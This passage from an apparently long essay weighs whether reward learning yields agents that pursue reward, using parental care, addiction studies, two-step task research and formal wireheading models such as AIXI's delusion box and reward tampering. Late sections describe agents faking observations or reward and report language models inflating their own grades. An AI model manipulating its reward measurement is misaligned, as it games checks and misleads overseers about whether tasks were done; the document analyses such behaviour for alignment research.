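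We can rule out relief from distress as the motive by supposing that the parent first takes a drug that removes all distress for the next ten minutes. If the parent still calmly chooses the child's safety, the aim was not relief. We can also explain to the parent the mistake that Herd attributes to them, and make sure they understand it. If the choice rested on that mistake, the parent would now change it. A parent who instead says "I know I would never find out, and I still want her to be safe" has not made an error about their own future reward.

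Herd could answer that the image of a suffering child keeps its weight in the parent's forecast whatever the parent is told. But then the parent is rejecting plans because they harm the child, despite knowing that the harm won't reduce their own reward, so calling this a forecast of reward seems misleading. It is close to Turner's claim that past reward has shaped what a person cares about. Herd and Turner would still disagree about whether a parent who thought more clearly would eventually stop giving the image that weight, and we could settle that only by looking at people's considered choices.

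### When direct reward wins

Real access to direct stimulation is a harder test than being asked whether you would refuse a machine, and at least one person did badly on it. *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman with an electrode in her thalamus, a structure deep in the brain. Stimulation gave her erotic sensations, and she came to use it compulsively. According to the passage quoted in Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008), at the worst times she stimulated herself all day, neglecting her hygiene and her family. She developed an ulcer on the finger that turned the dial, and often tampered with the device to make it stronger.

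Portenoy and colleagues conclude that people can become addicted to deep brain stimulation. But the same woman sometimes begged others to limit her access to the device, then soon demanded it back. Someone who put stimulation first would have had no reason to ask for limits. She seems to have had other aims but repeatedly chose stimulation over them. Her case was also unusual because, according to a summary by the anonymous blogger geekonacid, *woman addicted to brain implant* (2009), she had the implant for chronic pain and had previously been addicted to opioid painkillers and alcohol. Unlike the parent in our example, she had pain relief as a reason to use the device.

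Hardly anyone seeks out such an electrode, but this is weak evidence that people put those they love ahead of reward, because brain surgery is dangerous and surgeons don't offer it for pleasure. Drugs are a better comparison because they are much easier to get. *Infralimbic Cortex Biases Preference Decision Making for Offspring over Competing Cocaine-Associated Stimuli* (Pereira and Morrell, 2020) reviews evidence about mothers who use them. Cocaine use by new mothers often damages their relationship with the child. But wanting to care for a child can also help mothers use less or abstain, and treatment that strengthens the relationship generally works better. Care and drugs evidently compete, and either can win. Some mothers may also stop because they fear losing custody, so abstinence alone doesn't prove that they stopped out of care for the child.

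Experimenters can test directly whether mother rats prefer pups or cocaine. Mattson et al. (2001), in *Comparison of two positive reinforcing stimuli*, taught mother rats to associate one chamber with three pups and another with a cocaine injection of 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, then tested which chamber they preferred. As a group, mothers preferred the pup chamber eight days after giving birth, but those tested on day 10 or day 16 preferred the cocaine chamber. Individual rats differed. Wansaw, Pereira and Morrell (2008), in *Characterization of maternal motivation in the lactating rat*, say that the larger subset chose the pup chamber on day 8 and the majority chose the cocaine chamber on day 16.

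Pereira and Morrell used a whole litter of eight pups and a much smaller dose of cocaine, 1 milligram per kilogram, chosen so that some mothers would prefer the pup chamber and others the cocaine chamber. On day 8 they temporarily silenced small regions at the front of the brain. Silencing the infralimbic cortex in nine rats shifted preferences towards cocaine, while silencing the neighbouring prelimbic cortex in seven others shifted them towards the pups. None of those seven chose the cocaine chamber.

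This is limited evidence about care, because in the 2020 study both chambers were empty during the test and the mother's choice did not affect any pup. Pups are also rewarding to a new mother, so the rats were choosing between places associated with two rewards, and a rat can't understand an offer of either. The experiments do show that a mother's attraction to her young can be weaker than her attraction to a drug, and that which is stronger depends on how long ago she gave birth and on the state of a small part of her brain. If human care is at all similar, it is not a fixed priority that holds whatever the alternative.

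### Pleasure, wanting and the learning signal

The surveys and the electrode concern different things. Nozick's machine offers the feeling of pleasure, but wanting is the pull towards something, and it doesn't always depend on pleasure. Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson, who study motivation in the brain, argue that people with addictions can increasingly want a drug without liking it any more than before. *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* describes two patients who could stimulate their own brains, and concludes that patients will do so at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure.

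The learning signal is different again, and need not feel like anything. In the temporal-difference update, the estimate of future reward changes only while there is a prediction error. Suppose a device gives a reward of 10 at each use, and no further reward follows. The user's estimate climbs towards 10, the error shrinks towards zero, and learning stops. Now suppose the device instead holds the error itself at +1. With a step size of 0.1, the estimate keeps rising by 0.1 at each use, however dull the experience is. Brains need not follow the formula exactly, but it shows how a device could strengthen a habit indefinitely without providing more pleasure.

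So someone who turns down Nozick's machine has refused a pleasant life, which is different from refusing reward. We can't tell from the surveys whether they would also turn down the reward signal if someone described it accurately. Most people have never thought about that signal and have no particular feeling about it. Refusing may also bring its own reward, such as pride or relief. A strict test would need a device that certainly drives the signal, a person who understands that it does, and a way to remove any reward that comes from refusing.

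### How much weight the premise can take

Turner's fourth premise was that most people who understand their reward circuitry still don't make reward their main aim. "Most" is hard to defend. The share of people who choose reality ranges from 13% to 90% depending on the scenario, and nearly all the evidence is about pleasure. People with real access to a drug or an electrode also sometimes do things they would have said they would never do.

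But Turner needs only some people, not most, to show that reward learning can produce an agent with other aims. These people must have learned to care about someone, understand what they would gain by giving that person up, and refuse even after seeing that they would never feel the loss. It seems very likely that such people exist, and Herd's theory explains them only by stretching "reward" to cover the other person's welfare. An addict who neglects a child doesn't refute this claim, but is evidence against the stronger claim that learned care will usually survive once direct reward is available.

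## Do people learn to care with or without a model of the world?

If some people would give up reward for someone they love, what that implies about other agents depends on how human care works. Suppose a parent looks after a child out of habit, because feeding and comforting the child have often brought reward. The parent's loyalty is then weak evidence about agents that plan, since habits don't involve comparing futures. But if the parent foresees what would happen to the child and gives up reward for that reason, the parent is a planner who does not aim at reward, and human care is evidence about planners too.

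This dilemma leaves out the mixed case that Pope and Turner describe, in which past reward teaches a parent to care and the parent then uses a model of the world to decide how to act on that care. How a parent came to care is therefore a separate question from how the parent now decides. Most experiments address the second question, which is also the more useful one here because an agent that decides by looking ahead is a planner wherever its values came from.

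### Habits that outlast their purpose

One way to tell habit from foresight is outcome devaluation, in which researchers make an outcome worthless and watch what the learner does next. The rats that kept pressing a lever for food that now repelled them were in an experiment of this type. *Action, Outcome, and Value* (Cushman, 2013) describes a milder version, in which the rat has eaten until it has lost interest in food. Under some conditions it still goes back to pressing the lever, and under others it behaves more like a planner.

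Suppose a father has given his daughter peanut butter on toast every morning for a year, and she has always beamed at him. Then a doctor tells him she has developed a peanut allergy. If his care consisted only of habits, he would keep serving the toast until she had a reaction. Almost any father would throw the jar away that day. He might reach for it half asleep the next morning, but he would stop when he remembered.

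Cases like this are good evidence that people's care depends on predictions about the child. They don't show why the father wants his daughter to be well, because he would throw the jar away just as quickly if he wanted only the satisfaction of having a healthy daughter. Devaluation tests can therefore distinguish habit from foresight, but they can't distinguish caring about the child from pursuing the reward of her being well.

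### A game with two steps

Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, designed a task that measures both model-based and model-free choice. Seventeen people each played 201 rounds. In each round, they first chose between two options. Each option led to its own coloured screen 70% of the time and to the other option's screen 30% of the time. There they made a second choice, which might win them money. The 70% and 30% stayed fixed, but the chances of winning drifted slowly, so people had to keep learning.

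The rare transitions are what distinguish the two kinds of learner. Suppose option A usually leads to the blue screen and option B to the green one. You choose A, land on green unexpectedly, and win. A model-free learner becomes more likely to choose A again, because choosing A ended in money. A planner notices that green now looks better and that B is the usual way to get there. Say that both screens were worth 0.5 before the win and green is worth 0.6 after it (the numbers are invented). The planner's values for the first choice are then:

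A: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53

B: 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57

So the planner leans towards B, although A has just paid off. The full pattern looks like this:

| What happened last time | Model-free learner | Model-based learner |
|---|---|---|
| Usual screen, win | Leans towards the same option | Leans towards the same option |
| Usual screen, no win | Leans towards the other option | Leans towards the other option |
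| Rare screen, win | Leans towards the same option | Leans towards the other option |
| Rare screen, no win | Leans towards the other option | Leans towards the same option |

The participants' choices fell between the two patterns. Winning made them more likely to repeat their first choice, as habit predicts, but the size of this effect depended on whether the transition had been usual or rare, as planning predicts. Daw and colleagues then estimated how much each kind of learning contributed, by assuming that people value an option at

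Q = w × Q(planned) + (1 − w) × Q(habit)

where w is 1 for a pure planner and 0 for a pure creature of habit. The median weights were 39% for planning and 61% for habit, though individuals varied a good deal.

They also scanned the participants' brains, looking at a signal in the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain, that earlier studies had found to resemble the temporal-difference error. The signal reflected both model-free and planned values, and it reflected planned values more in people who planned more. On the standard account, it comes from a model-free system and should reflect no knowledge of how the game works. If this finding is right, even the signal that trains human habits draws partly on a model of the world, and a parent's habits of care may never have been purely model-free.

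### Planners with the wrong model

The 61% for habit may be much too high. In *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?*, Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare describe getting results in a task of this type that neither kind of learning could explain. They decided that their participants must have misunderstood the game, so they replaced the abstract symbols and probabilities in the instructions with a story about causes and effects in a physical system. They expected the new instructions to reduce confusion, but the change also removed all evidence of model-free learning.

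*Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task* (Hare and Feher da Silva, 2020) concludes that people who receive more detailed instructions make primarily model-based choices. People who plan but misunderstand the game can appear to choose out of habit. For example, a player might wrongly believe that choosing A at the start improves the odds of winning on whichever screen comes next. After winning on a screen that A rarely leads to, that player would choose A again, because they are planning with a false model of the game.

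*A note on the analysis of two-stage task results* (Feher da Silva and Hare, 2018) shows that the opposite mistake is also possible, because under some conditions a purely model-free agent produces the pattern that researchers usually take as a sign of planning. So we can't treat any single percentage from these tasks as the share of human choice that comes from habit.

How much people plan also seems to depend on what they know and what they stand to gain. Castro-Rodrigues, Akam and colleagues (2020) conclude that whether people use a model depends mainly on explicit knowledge of the task's structure. But Konovalov and Krajbich (2020), in *Mouse tracking reveals structure knowledge in the absence of model-based choice*, found signs in people's mouse movements that they had learned a task's structure without using it to choose. Ignoring the structure may be sensible when planning brings no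 benefit, and *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* notes that the original two-step task offered no incentive to plan. Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025), in *When models matter*, tested whether people can learn which strategy to use, and concluded that the demands of the environment guide the balance between model-based and model-free control.

Parents usually know a lot about their children and could lose a great deal by choosing badly. If these findings hold outside the laboratory, planning should matter more in a parent's serious decisions than in an experimental game with Tibetan characters.

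### Shocks for a stranger

None of those games involved anyone else's welfare. *Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others* (Lockwood, Klein-Flügge and colleagues, 2020) adapted the task so that the outcomes were moderately painful electric shocks. In some blocks the shocks were for the participant, and in others for a stranger who was also taking part. At the end, each of them received a tenth of the shocks that the participant's choices had assigned to them. Forty-one people took part, and the analysis covers 9,792 choices made by 36 of them.

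The estimated weight on planning, relative to habit, was 0.55 when people chose for themselves and 0.45 when they chose for the stranger. Planning had about as much influence on choices for the stranger as on choices for oneself, so the results don't support the conclusion that people think less carefully about others. The weight was lower because habit had more influence on choices for the stranger. Most of the difference came from what people did after a shock. They were more likely to abandon an option that had just hurt the stranger than one that had just hurt them, even when the shock had followed a rare transition and the option was still a good one.

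Lockwood and colleagues suggest that people may avoid harmful actions automatically, by default. They think it unlikely that people made less effort for a stranger, because participants rated the stranger's shocks as just as unpleasant as their own and took about as long to choose for the stranger as for themselves. However, they don't rule it out, and they accept that behaviour that looks model-free may come from a different model of the task. The difference between choosing for oneself and for a stranger is also modest and comes from a small sample, so the study supports a shift in the balance between model-free and model-based learning rather than a separate way of choosing for others.

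The participants in this study were in a very different position from a loving parent, because they had no shared history with the stranger and no future together to plan for. Planning also had no practical advantage, since simulated players who relied purely on habit collected about as many shocks as those who relied purely on planning. A parent might also rely on habit if planning made no difference to the child.

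More importantly, the participants didn't learn to care during the experiment. They learned which pictures led to shocks, and whatever made them want to spare the stranger was there from the start. The study is therefore about how people find ways to act on their concern for others. Their choices showed clear signs of planning, even though they hardly knew the stranger and the task gave them no reason to plan.

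### Recoiling from the act

The strongest case for model-free care comes from research on people's aversion to violent acts. Cushman reports an experiment in which participants performed pretend violence, such as shooting someone with a fake gun or hitting a plastic baby doll against a table. Everyone knew that no harm would result. Yet their blood vessels constricted, a sign of aversion, more than when they watched someone else do the same thing or made similar nonviolent movements. If they had been reacting to an imagined injury, watching should have affected them just as much. Cushman concludes that people attach negative value to the act itself as well as to its consequences.

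He attributes the value of an act itself to model-free learning and the value of its consequences to model-based learning. This could explain why someone recoils from hitting a doll even though they know it's a doll.

*Models of morality* (Crockett, 2013) makes a similar proposal with three systems instead of two. It adds to planning and habit a Pavlovian system, which produces fixed, automatic responses such as drawing back from anything that predicts something unpleasant. Crockett compares a decision to a vote among the three. People are much less willing to approve of pushing a large man off a bridge to save five others from a runaway trolley than of dropping him through a trapdoor by flipping a switch, although one man dies and five live in both cases. On Crockett's account, children learn early that pushing people leads to punishment and distress, whereas flipping switches has no such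 history. Pushing also brings to mind screams and frightened faces, which trigger the Pavlovian response.

The results on shocks fit these proposals only partly. In exploratory analyses, Lockwood and colleagues found that the people who most strongly rejected harming one person to help several were also the most model-free when choosing for the stranger, as the proposals predict. Model-free learning should also be associated with judging acts by how awful they would feel to perform, but the analyses found no such link. They instead linked it to judging acts by how much suffering they cause. Lockwood and colleagues note that this might be because a model-free learner responds directly to recent outcomes. Still, the finding makes it look less certain that habit goes with judging acts and planning with judging outcomes.

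Both proposals also allow planning and habit to influence each other. Crockett suggests that people can retrain their habits by imagining events. A new parent who vividly imagines slipping on the stairs with the baby might start to feel uneasy at the top of the stairs without ever having slipped. In the other direction, Cushman cites evidence that model-free learning helps determine which thoughts people hold in mind while they reason. A parent planning the weekend might have the child in mind from the start because thinking about the child has led to reward before.

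Crockett also says that when people look ahead and come to something awful, they tend to stop exploring that line of thought, even when something good lies beyond it and stopping works against them. A parent considering the device might get as far as "she would be all alone" and never weigh the years of satisfaction that follow. The refusal would then come from a reflex that cuts planning short, so telling the parent about the satisfaction might not be enough to change the answer.

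### The savings account and the vaccination

An aversion to certain acts is only a small part of caring for a child. Most people would find it very hard to hit any baby, even one they had no wish to raise. Caring also means promoting the child's welfare, and much of that takes years.

Most parents who open a savings account for a newborn have never sent a child to university. Model-free learning would need many repetitions to carry value back from a degree to the account, which these parents haven't had. As Cushman explains, a learner without a model can't compare where different sequences of actions would lead. It therefore can't choose the account for the sake of a degree eighteen years away.

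Vaccination is an even clearer case, because habit and foresight would lead to different actions. The parent has spent months learning that making the baby cry is bad and that comforting the baby is good. The needle makes the baby scream, and if the vaccine works, the child doesn't get the illness but the parent receives no reward for preventing it. Parents still have their babies vaccinated because they expect the vaccine to protect the babies.

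When a parent compares schools, moves house, and changes the plan when the child turns out to hate mathematics, each change depends on new information about that child. A general habit, such as doing what doctors recommend, may explain a single appointment, but it is a much less plausible explanation for this behavior. Even Herd, who thinks that people pursue reward, accepts that they plan their important decisions, and Byrnes describes the whole brain as an actor-critic system with a model of the world.

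### A sudden taste for salt

An experiment with rats suggests that stored values and foresight, the two options considered so far, leave something out. It closely resembles the experiment with rats and a salty sprayer that Pope described to Filan, but differs in important details.

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, put rats in a chamber where a metal lever sometimes emerged from the wall with a particular sound. Each time it did, a tube delivered a solution about three times as salty as seawater into the rat's mouth. The rats hated it and learned to turn away from the lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall. A second lever signalled sugar water, which they liked, and a third signalled nothing.

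After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected the rats with drugs that mimic the body's signals of severe salt deficiency. The rats had never been short of salt before. The next day, the salt lever appeared without any salt. The rats went to it on its first appearance that day, sniffed it and nibbled it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any previous day. They treated the other two levers much as before. Once their salt levels had recovered, the salt lever lost much of its appeal, although they hadn't tasted the strong solution since the day of the test.

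A simple model-free learner couldn't do this. Every past experience had given the lever a negative stored value, which could rise only after the rat tasted the salt again and enjoyed it (Dayan and Berridge, 2014, *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*).

A simple planner would have trouble too. It could predict intense salt from the lever, but it would then need a value for intense salt, and all its memories of intense salt were unpleasant. Dayan and Berridge compare planning to searching a tree whose leaves are predicted outcomes, and the rats' tree had no leaf for pleasant saltiness. The rats' behaviour also wasn't a sensible plan, because the lever wasn't salty and pressing it had never produced salt.

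Dayan and Berridge propose that the rats did use a model, but only to predict what was coming, and that the state of their bodies then determined how attractive that prediction was. On this view, the animal learns that the lever signals salt, while inherited circuitry sets the value of salt at that moment, so no new reward is needed to update it.

Human care might work partly in this way. Someone who has always left the room when a baby cried may find, after having a baby of their own, that they want to go to a crying baby. If inherited circuitry produces that change, the parent didn't learn that part of their care from reward. Pope's example already raised this difficulty for Turner's first premise. The comparison is speculative, since a taste for salt is much simpler than love and disappears once the body no longer needs salt.

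There are also strategies halfway between habit and planning. Momennejad (2017) tested one that researchers call the successor representation. A learner of this type stores, for each situation, a prediction of which situations tend to follow, and combines it with what those situations are currently worth:

V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) R(s′)

Here M(s, s′) is how often the learner expects to reach situation s′ after starting from s, with later visits counting for less, and R(s′) is the reward it now expects there. If R changes, V changes immediately, but if the route through the world changes, M is out of date until the learner has new experience. A father who relied on this strategy would think less of the trip to the park as soon as he learned that his daughter had become afraid of ducks. But if the path to the park now ran beside a busy road, he would value the trip as before until he had walked it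 a few times. In two behavioural studies, Momennejad found that people adjust more easily to changes in reward than to changes in the route. So a person can respond intelligently to news about what matters without planning everything again.

### Where the evidence points

The evidence favours the view that people use a model of the world when they care for others. The main evidence comes from ordinary life. Habit can't explain why parents change what they do as soon as they learn that it harms their child, or why they make sacrifices for benefits that are years away. In laboratory tasks, people also plan even for strangers, and much of what looked like habit may have been planning with a mistaken model. So the human case can't be dismissed on the grounds that people care only from habit.

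But people don't act on planning alone. Stored aversions make some acts hard to perform, and reflexes may stop a parent from thinking a terrible option through. If these keep parents loyal, a machine that searched its options more thoroughly might not be loyal in the same way. The strongest evidence against this worry would be a parent who had thought the offer through, including the satisfaction it would bring, and still refused it.

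The second horn also has two parts, that people plan and that they don't aim at reward. These experiments support only the first, because a planner who wanted only their own satisfaction could make the same choices.

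## What a planning agent plans for

A planning agent scores the futures it imagines with what we can call an evaluator, and describing the agent as "model-based" doesn't specify what that evaluator is. A parent who wants the child to be well and a parent who wants only their own satisfaction have different evaluators, but both may open a savings account, compare schools and throw away the peanut butter.

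The mathematics of planning also keeps prediction and scoring apart. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, give the value of a policy π as

V(π) = E_ξ[u | π]

Here ξ is the agent's beliefs about how the world works, and u is a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible course of events. E is the average of those numbers, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each course of events is if it follows π. For a reinforcement learner, u is usually the discounted sum of its rewards, but the formula works with any utility function. Two agents with the same accurate beliefs about the parent's device could therefore still disagree about using it.

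### Four agents

In the formulas below, s is the present situation, a is an action, p is a plan and o is an outcome. P(o | p) is the probability, according to the agent's model, that plan p leads to outcome o. The sign Σ means that the agent multiplies each possible outcome's score by its probability and adds the results.

1. The habit agent doesn't plan. It has stored a value for each action in each situation, and takes the action with the highest Q(s, a).
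2. The value planner takes the plan with the highest Σ P(o | p) V(f(o)). Here f(o) lists the features of the outcome that the agent has concepts for, such as a child being well or being alone. V is a value function over those features, which the agent has learned from past reward.
3. The signal planner takes the plan with the highest Σ P(o | p) r(o), where r(o) is the reading that the agent expects its reward signal to show if o happens.
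4. The function planner takes the plan with the highest Σ P(o | p) R(o), where R is the agent's reward function as it stands at the moment of choosing.

The signal planner and the function planner behave differently when a plan would interfere with how the reward function produces the reward signal. The signal planner favors plans that it predicts will lead to a high signal, however that signal is produced. The function planner judges predicted outcomes by its current reward function, so it gives no weight to a high signal from an altered one.

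### A sick child and a device

Suppose a child has a fever, and nursing the child through the night yields a reward of 5. A device in the next room would raise the parent's reward signal to 100, but a parent who used it would neglect the child. The parent's present value for a neglected child is −20. The parent has never used the device, so it has no learned value. Each plan has only one possible outcome, so the calculation needs no probabilities.

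| Agent | Score for nursing | Score for the device | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit agent | 5, from past nights | 0, from no experience | Nurse |
| Value planner | 5 | −20 for the neglected child, 0 for the device | Nurse |
| Signal planner | 5 | 100 | Device |
| Function planner | 5 | −20 | Nurse |

The habit agent nurses the child, but it hasn't rejected the device. It would ignore the device even if the device also cured fevers, whereas a value planner that knew about the cure would probably switch it on. The habit agent might also change its behavior after using the device once by accident, as the next section discusses.

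The signal planner may know everything the value planner knows. It predicts that the child will cry and that nobody will come, but this doesn't lower its score for the device, because the device keeps the signal at 100 whatever happens to the child. On a night with no device in the house, it would nurse the child as reliably as the others. It would also hesitate if it doubted that the device worked. Suppose the signal would be −20 if the device failed and the child was neglected. If q is the probability that the device works, the signal planner uses it when 100q − 20(1 − q) is more than 5, or when q is above about 21%.

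So planning alone doesn't lead an agent to choose the device, and two of the three planners refuse it knowing what it does. But the example assumes the parent's care, which Turner's argument has to explain. The −20 represents that care, and the arithmetic shows only that a planner with such a score will act on it.

### A smile on a screen

The function planner refused the device because its reward function registered neglect. Suppose instead that the function gives 5 whenever the parent sees the child smile and 0 otherwise. Nursing a feverish child might lead to a smile on three nights out of five, for an average score of 0.6 × 5 = 3. A screen by the bed that plays a convincing video of the child smiling scores 5 every time, so the function planner now prefers the screen.

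It does so without altering its reward function and without being deceived. The parent in this example knows the smile is a recording, but the reward function takes only the sight of a smile as input, so that knowledge doesn't affect the score.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes between an agent changing its reward function and an agent feeding false information to an unchanged reward function. One example is an imagined self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, makes itself appear to have arrived, and stops driving. The human example is virtual reality, which people build partly to fool their own reward circuitry into responding as if they were somewhere more interesting.

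The value planner might choose either way, depending on whether credit assignment has taught it to value the child's welfare or the sight of a smile. Pope and Turner's story about smiles leaves open which of these it learns to value.

A parent who refuses a lifelong illusion that their child is flourishing is therefore not behaving like a function planner with a smile circuit. People could hardly be function planners in the strict sense anyway, because they can't query their reward circuitry about imagined cases the way a machine might run a program. The rats that revalued salt before tasting it again suggest a partial exception, but human care is mainly evidence about value planners.

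### Desires that a separate process edits

A value planner needs some process to give its features their values. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* (2021), Byrnes describes one by splitting the learner into two parts. One is a planner that has a model of the world and begins with no desires. The other, which he calls a demon, stands for the learning algorithm and can see the reward signal and edit the planner's desires.

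Suppose the planner gives a scenario 10 points of desire, and when it happens the reward signal is −5. The editing process then changes the planner's desires to reduce the gap. It has no model of the world, the reward function or what the desires mean, so it has to use rules of thumb, such as adjusting the desire for whatever the planner is thinking about. After many such edits, the planner's desires roughly match the rewards it has received.

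Byrnes calls the combination of the two parts a reward-maximizing agent, but the planner inside only pursues its desires. Those desires attach to concepts in its model of the world, such as candy or a friend. The reward signal is outside the planner, which might not have a concept of it.

This seems to conflict with Byrnes's own definition of a model-based agent as one that takes the actions it predicts will lead to high reward, but only because "predicted reward" has two meanings. It can mean a score from a learned function fitted to past rewards, or a belief about what the reward signal will read. The parent may firmly believe that the device would drive the signal to 100. A value planner treats that as one more fact about the outcome, so it affects the choice only if the parent has learned to value a high reward signal.

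Byrnes accepts that this could happen if the planner is thinking about the reward signal when an unexpected reward arrives. Timing is one of three factors he says affect how often it would. If credit goes mainly to whatever comes slightly before an unexpected reward, the signal itself arrives too late to get much credit. He also suspects that the brain may favour simple predictors based on the senses over abstract ones, such as a concept of one's own reward circuitry.

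The third consideration is that the first concept to predict a reward tends to keep the credit. Byrnes calls this "finders keepers", and psychologists who study conditioning call a related effect blocking. The learning rule for a simple value function shows how it works. After each reward, every concept w that is active changes by

w ← w + α(reward − predicted reward)

where the predicted reward is the sum of the active weights. A child who often gets a reward of 10 from candy will end up with a weight of 10 on eating candy. Years later, the child learns that candy causes certain signals in the brain. At the next piece of candy both concepts are active, and the prediction is 10 + 0. The reward is 10, so the error is zero and the concept of brain signals gains nothing. Had the child known about both from the start, the two weights would have risen together and each would have stopped at 5.

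The order of learning therefore matters a good deal. People form most of their attachments before they know anything about reward circuitry. A machine that had a concept of its own reward before training began would lack this protection, and Turner has conceded that this may be true of language models.

For these reasons Byrnes expects a planner of this kind to want reward a little, alongside many other things. In the parent example, a modest desire for reward might change little. If c is the learned value of one point on the reward signal, added to the scores the parent already gives, nursing scores 5 + 5c and the device scores −20 + 100c. With c at 0.1, the parent wants reward but still prefers nursing, by 5.5 to −10. The parent prefers the device only when c is above about 0.26.

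Byrnes concludes that a planner with learned desires is generally trying to do something other than maximize the reward signal. He doesn't claim certainty, and says a robot might or might not want to seize the remote control that delivers its reward.

This reassurance has a weakness, because the editing process keeps pushing the value function towards a correct estimate of future reward. If the value function became correct everywhere, including for plans the agent had never tried, it would give the device 100 and rank every plan just as a signal planner would. The value planner refuses the device because its estimate of future reward is wrong. Byrnes's argument therefore depends on the planner learning from a limited range of experience and having no other way to correct the estimate.

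His planner can revise its own estimates to some extent by imagining a sequence of events, noticing that its value function doesn't match its predictions of immediate reward, and adjusting one to fit the other. If it had somehow come to predict a reward of 100 from the device, this reflection could make the device attractive before the first use. Byrnes thinks that only the editing process can systematically tie desires to particular things in the world. That seems right early in learning, but it is less clear for an agent with a detailed theory of its own reward system.

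### When the score is part of what the agent observes

Much of the formal work on wireheading concerns signal planners. AIXI, the theoretical agent that Turner contrasts with people, is one by definition. It considers every computer program that could have produced its observations so far and weights each by 2^−length, so a program one bit shorter counts twice as much. It then takes the action with the highest expected reward, averaged over all these programs. The utility of a history is the reward in its latest observation. Because AIXI is defined to maximize reward, studying it can't show whether learning from reward would have produced that aim.

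In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau examined what agents modelled on AIXI would do with a delusion box, which sits between the world and the agent's senses. With each action, the agent can also send the box a short program that rewrites the next observation. The observation includes a reward between 0 and 1, so a reinforcement learner can program the box to set its reward to 1 forever.

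Their argument compares two values. Let P be the agent's estimate of the probability that a delusion box exists, and let r̄ be the average reward it expects if it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least P × 1. Leaving it alone is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P) × 1, on the generous assumption that a world without a box would always give full reward. The agent will therefore use the box at the latest when

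P > 1/(2 − r̄)

An agent that expects an average of 0.5 needs to be about 67% sure of the box, and one that expects 0.9 needs to be about 91% sure. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to become that sure. They present their results as "statements" supported by "arguments", and give full proofs only where they can.

The result depends on the assumption that the agent's utility is the reward it observes, but removing the reward signal isn't enough to avoid the problem. Ring and Orseau also consider a goal-seeking agent, which has no reward signal and gets a utility of 1 when its observations show that it has reached its goal. Each step of delay halves the value of success. Suppose that real work would reach the goal in ten steps, but the box could fake the observations of success in three. Success is then worth 2⁻¹⁰ through real work and 2⁻³ through the box. The agent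 should use the box if it thinks the chance that the box exists is more than 2⁻⁷, which is less than 1%.

The goal-seeking agent is in the same position as the parent who scores only the sight of a smile. Ring and Orseau point out that the reinforcement learner can falsify its reward and leave its other observations intact, but the goal-seeking agent has to blind itself, which they think makes it more like a person on drugs. Of the four kinds of agent they compare, only the one that seeks knowledge would avoid constant use of the box, because it learns nothing from observations it has written itself.

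*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) extends this kind of analysis to tasks with many steps. It derives conditions under which an agent that controls the measurement of its reward does strictly better by manipulating the measurement than by doing the task. The proof again assumes an agent that maximizes the measured reward. In the paper's experiments, language models inflated the grades they gave themselves when those grades fed into their reward. This is a real case of manipulating the measurement, but the models might have done it out of habit, so it doesn't show that they were planning for the signal.

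### Scoring the world by present standards

Other researchers have tried to design planners without this weakness. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) summarizes Daniel Dewey's 2011 argument that reinforcement learners would alter their surroundings to get reward whether or not they achieved what their designers wanted. Dewey's alternative was an agent that scores whole histories of actions and observations with its own utility function. Such an agent is a function planner. It scores every imagined history with its present utility function, so a plan scores no higher for installing a more generous one later.

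The function planner can also avoid the fake smile because its utility function reads the whole history. That history would include the parent switching on the video, so the function could give no credit for any smile that followed. Everitt and colleagues show that some function of the history can always rule out false inputs, provided that some fixed way of acting reliably does the task. The function could give credit only to an agent that had acted that way so far. They add that this doesn't help in practice, because a designer who knew the right way to act could program it directly. A useful function would have to recognize when the child is well, whatever the parent did to achieve that.

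Hibbard's proposal goes further towards the world itself. The agent first infers a model of its surroundings from everything it has done and observed, and then computes utility from the state of the model:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h) u(h, z)

Here h is the agent's history and z is one possible history of hidden events in the world. Suppose the utility is 1 if the child is well and 0 if not. Under the parent's model, the child might have an 80% chance of being well after a night of nursing, for an expected utility of 0.8. After a night of recorded smiles the chance might be 30%, because in the model the smiles come from the video. The parent therefore nurses the child. The model's predictions have to depend on the agent's past actions as well as its observations, since a parent who forgot switching on the video might mistake the recorded smile for a real one.

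Hibbard got the idea partly from thinking about his dogs. They were out of sight while he wrote, but he believed they were resting in the kitchen and reasonably happy. He cares about the dogs as his model represents them, so he would avoid any delusion that stopped him from knowing how they were. In his 2013 note, he explains in the same way why he avoids methamphetamine, which he predicts would stop him valuing his health and his wife.

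The proposal assumes that the designer can describe dogs, or a child's welfare, well enough for the description to match something in a model the agent hasn't learned yet. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps searching. Hibbard also says that he has shown the idea to work in two simple examples but hasn't proved it for a broad class of agents.

Everitt and colleagues also point out that further training can change how an agent represents its beliefs. An agent that is 90% sure of one state and 10% sure of another might first record this as (0.9, 0.1) and later record the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A utility function that takes those numbers as input would then favour the opposite behaviour, even though nothing in the world had changed.

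Their own analysis of planning with the current reward function starts from a small change to the usual sum of rewards. A standard agent maximizes

Σ R(S_t; Θ_t)

where S_t is the state of the world at time t and Θ_t is the setting of the reward function at that time. An agent that uses its current reward function maximizes

Σ R(S_t; Θ_now)

In the first sum, the agent can gain by changing a future Θ. The second sum uses Θ_now, which the agent can't change because it is already in place when the agent chooses.

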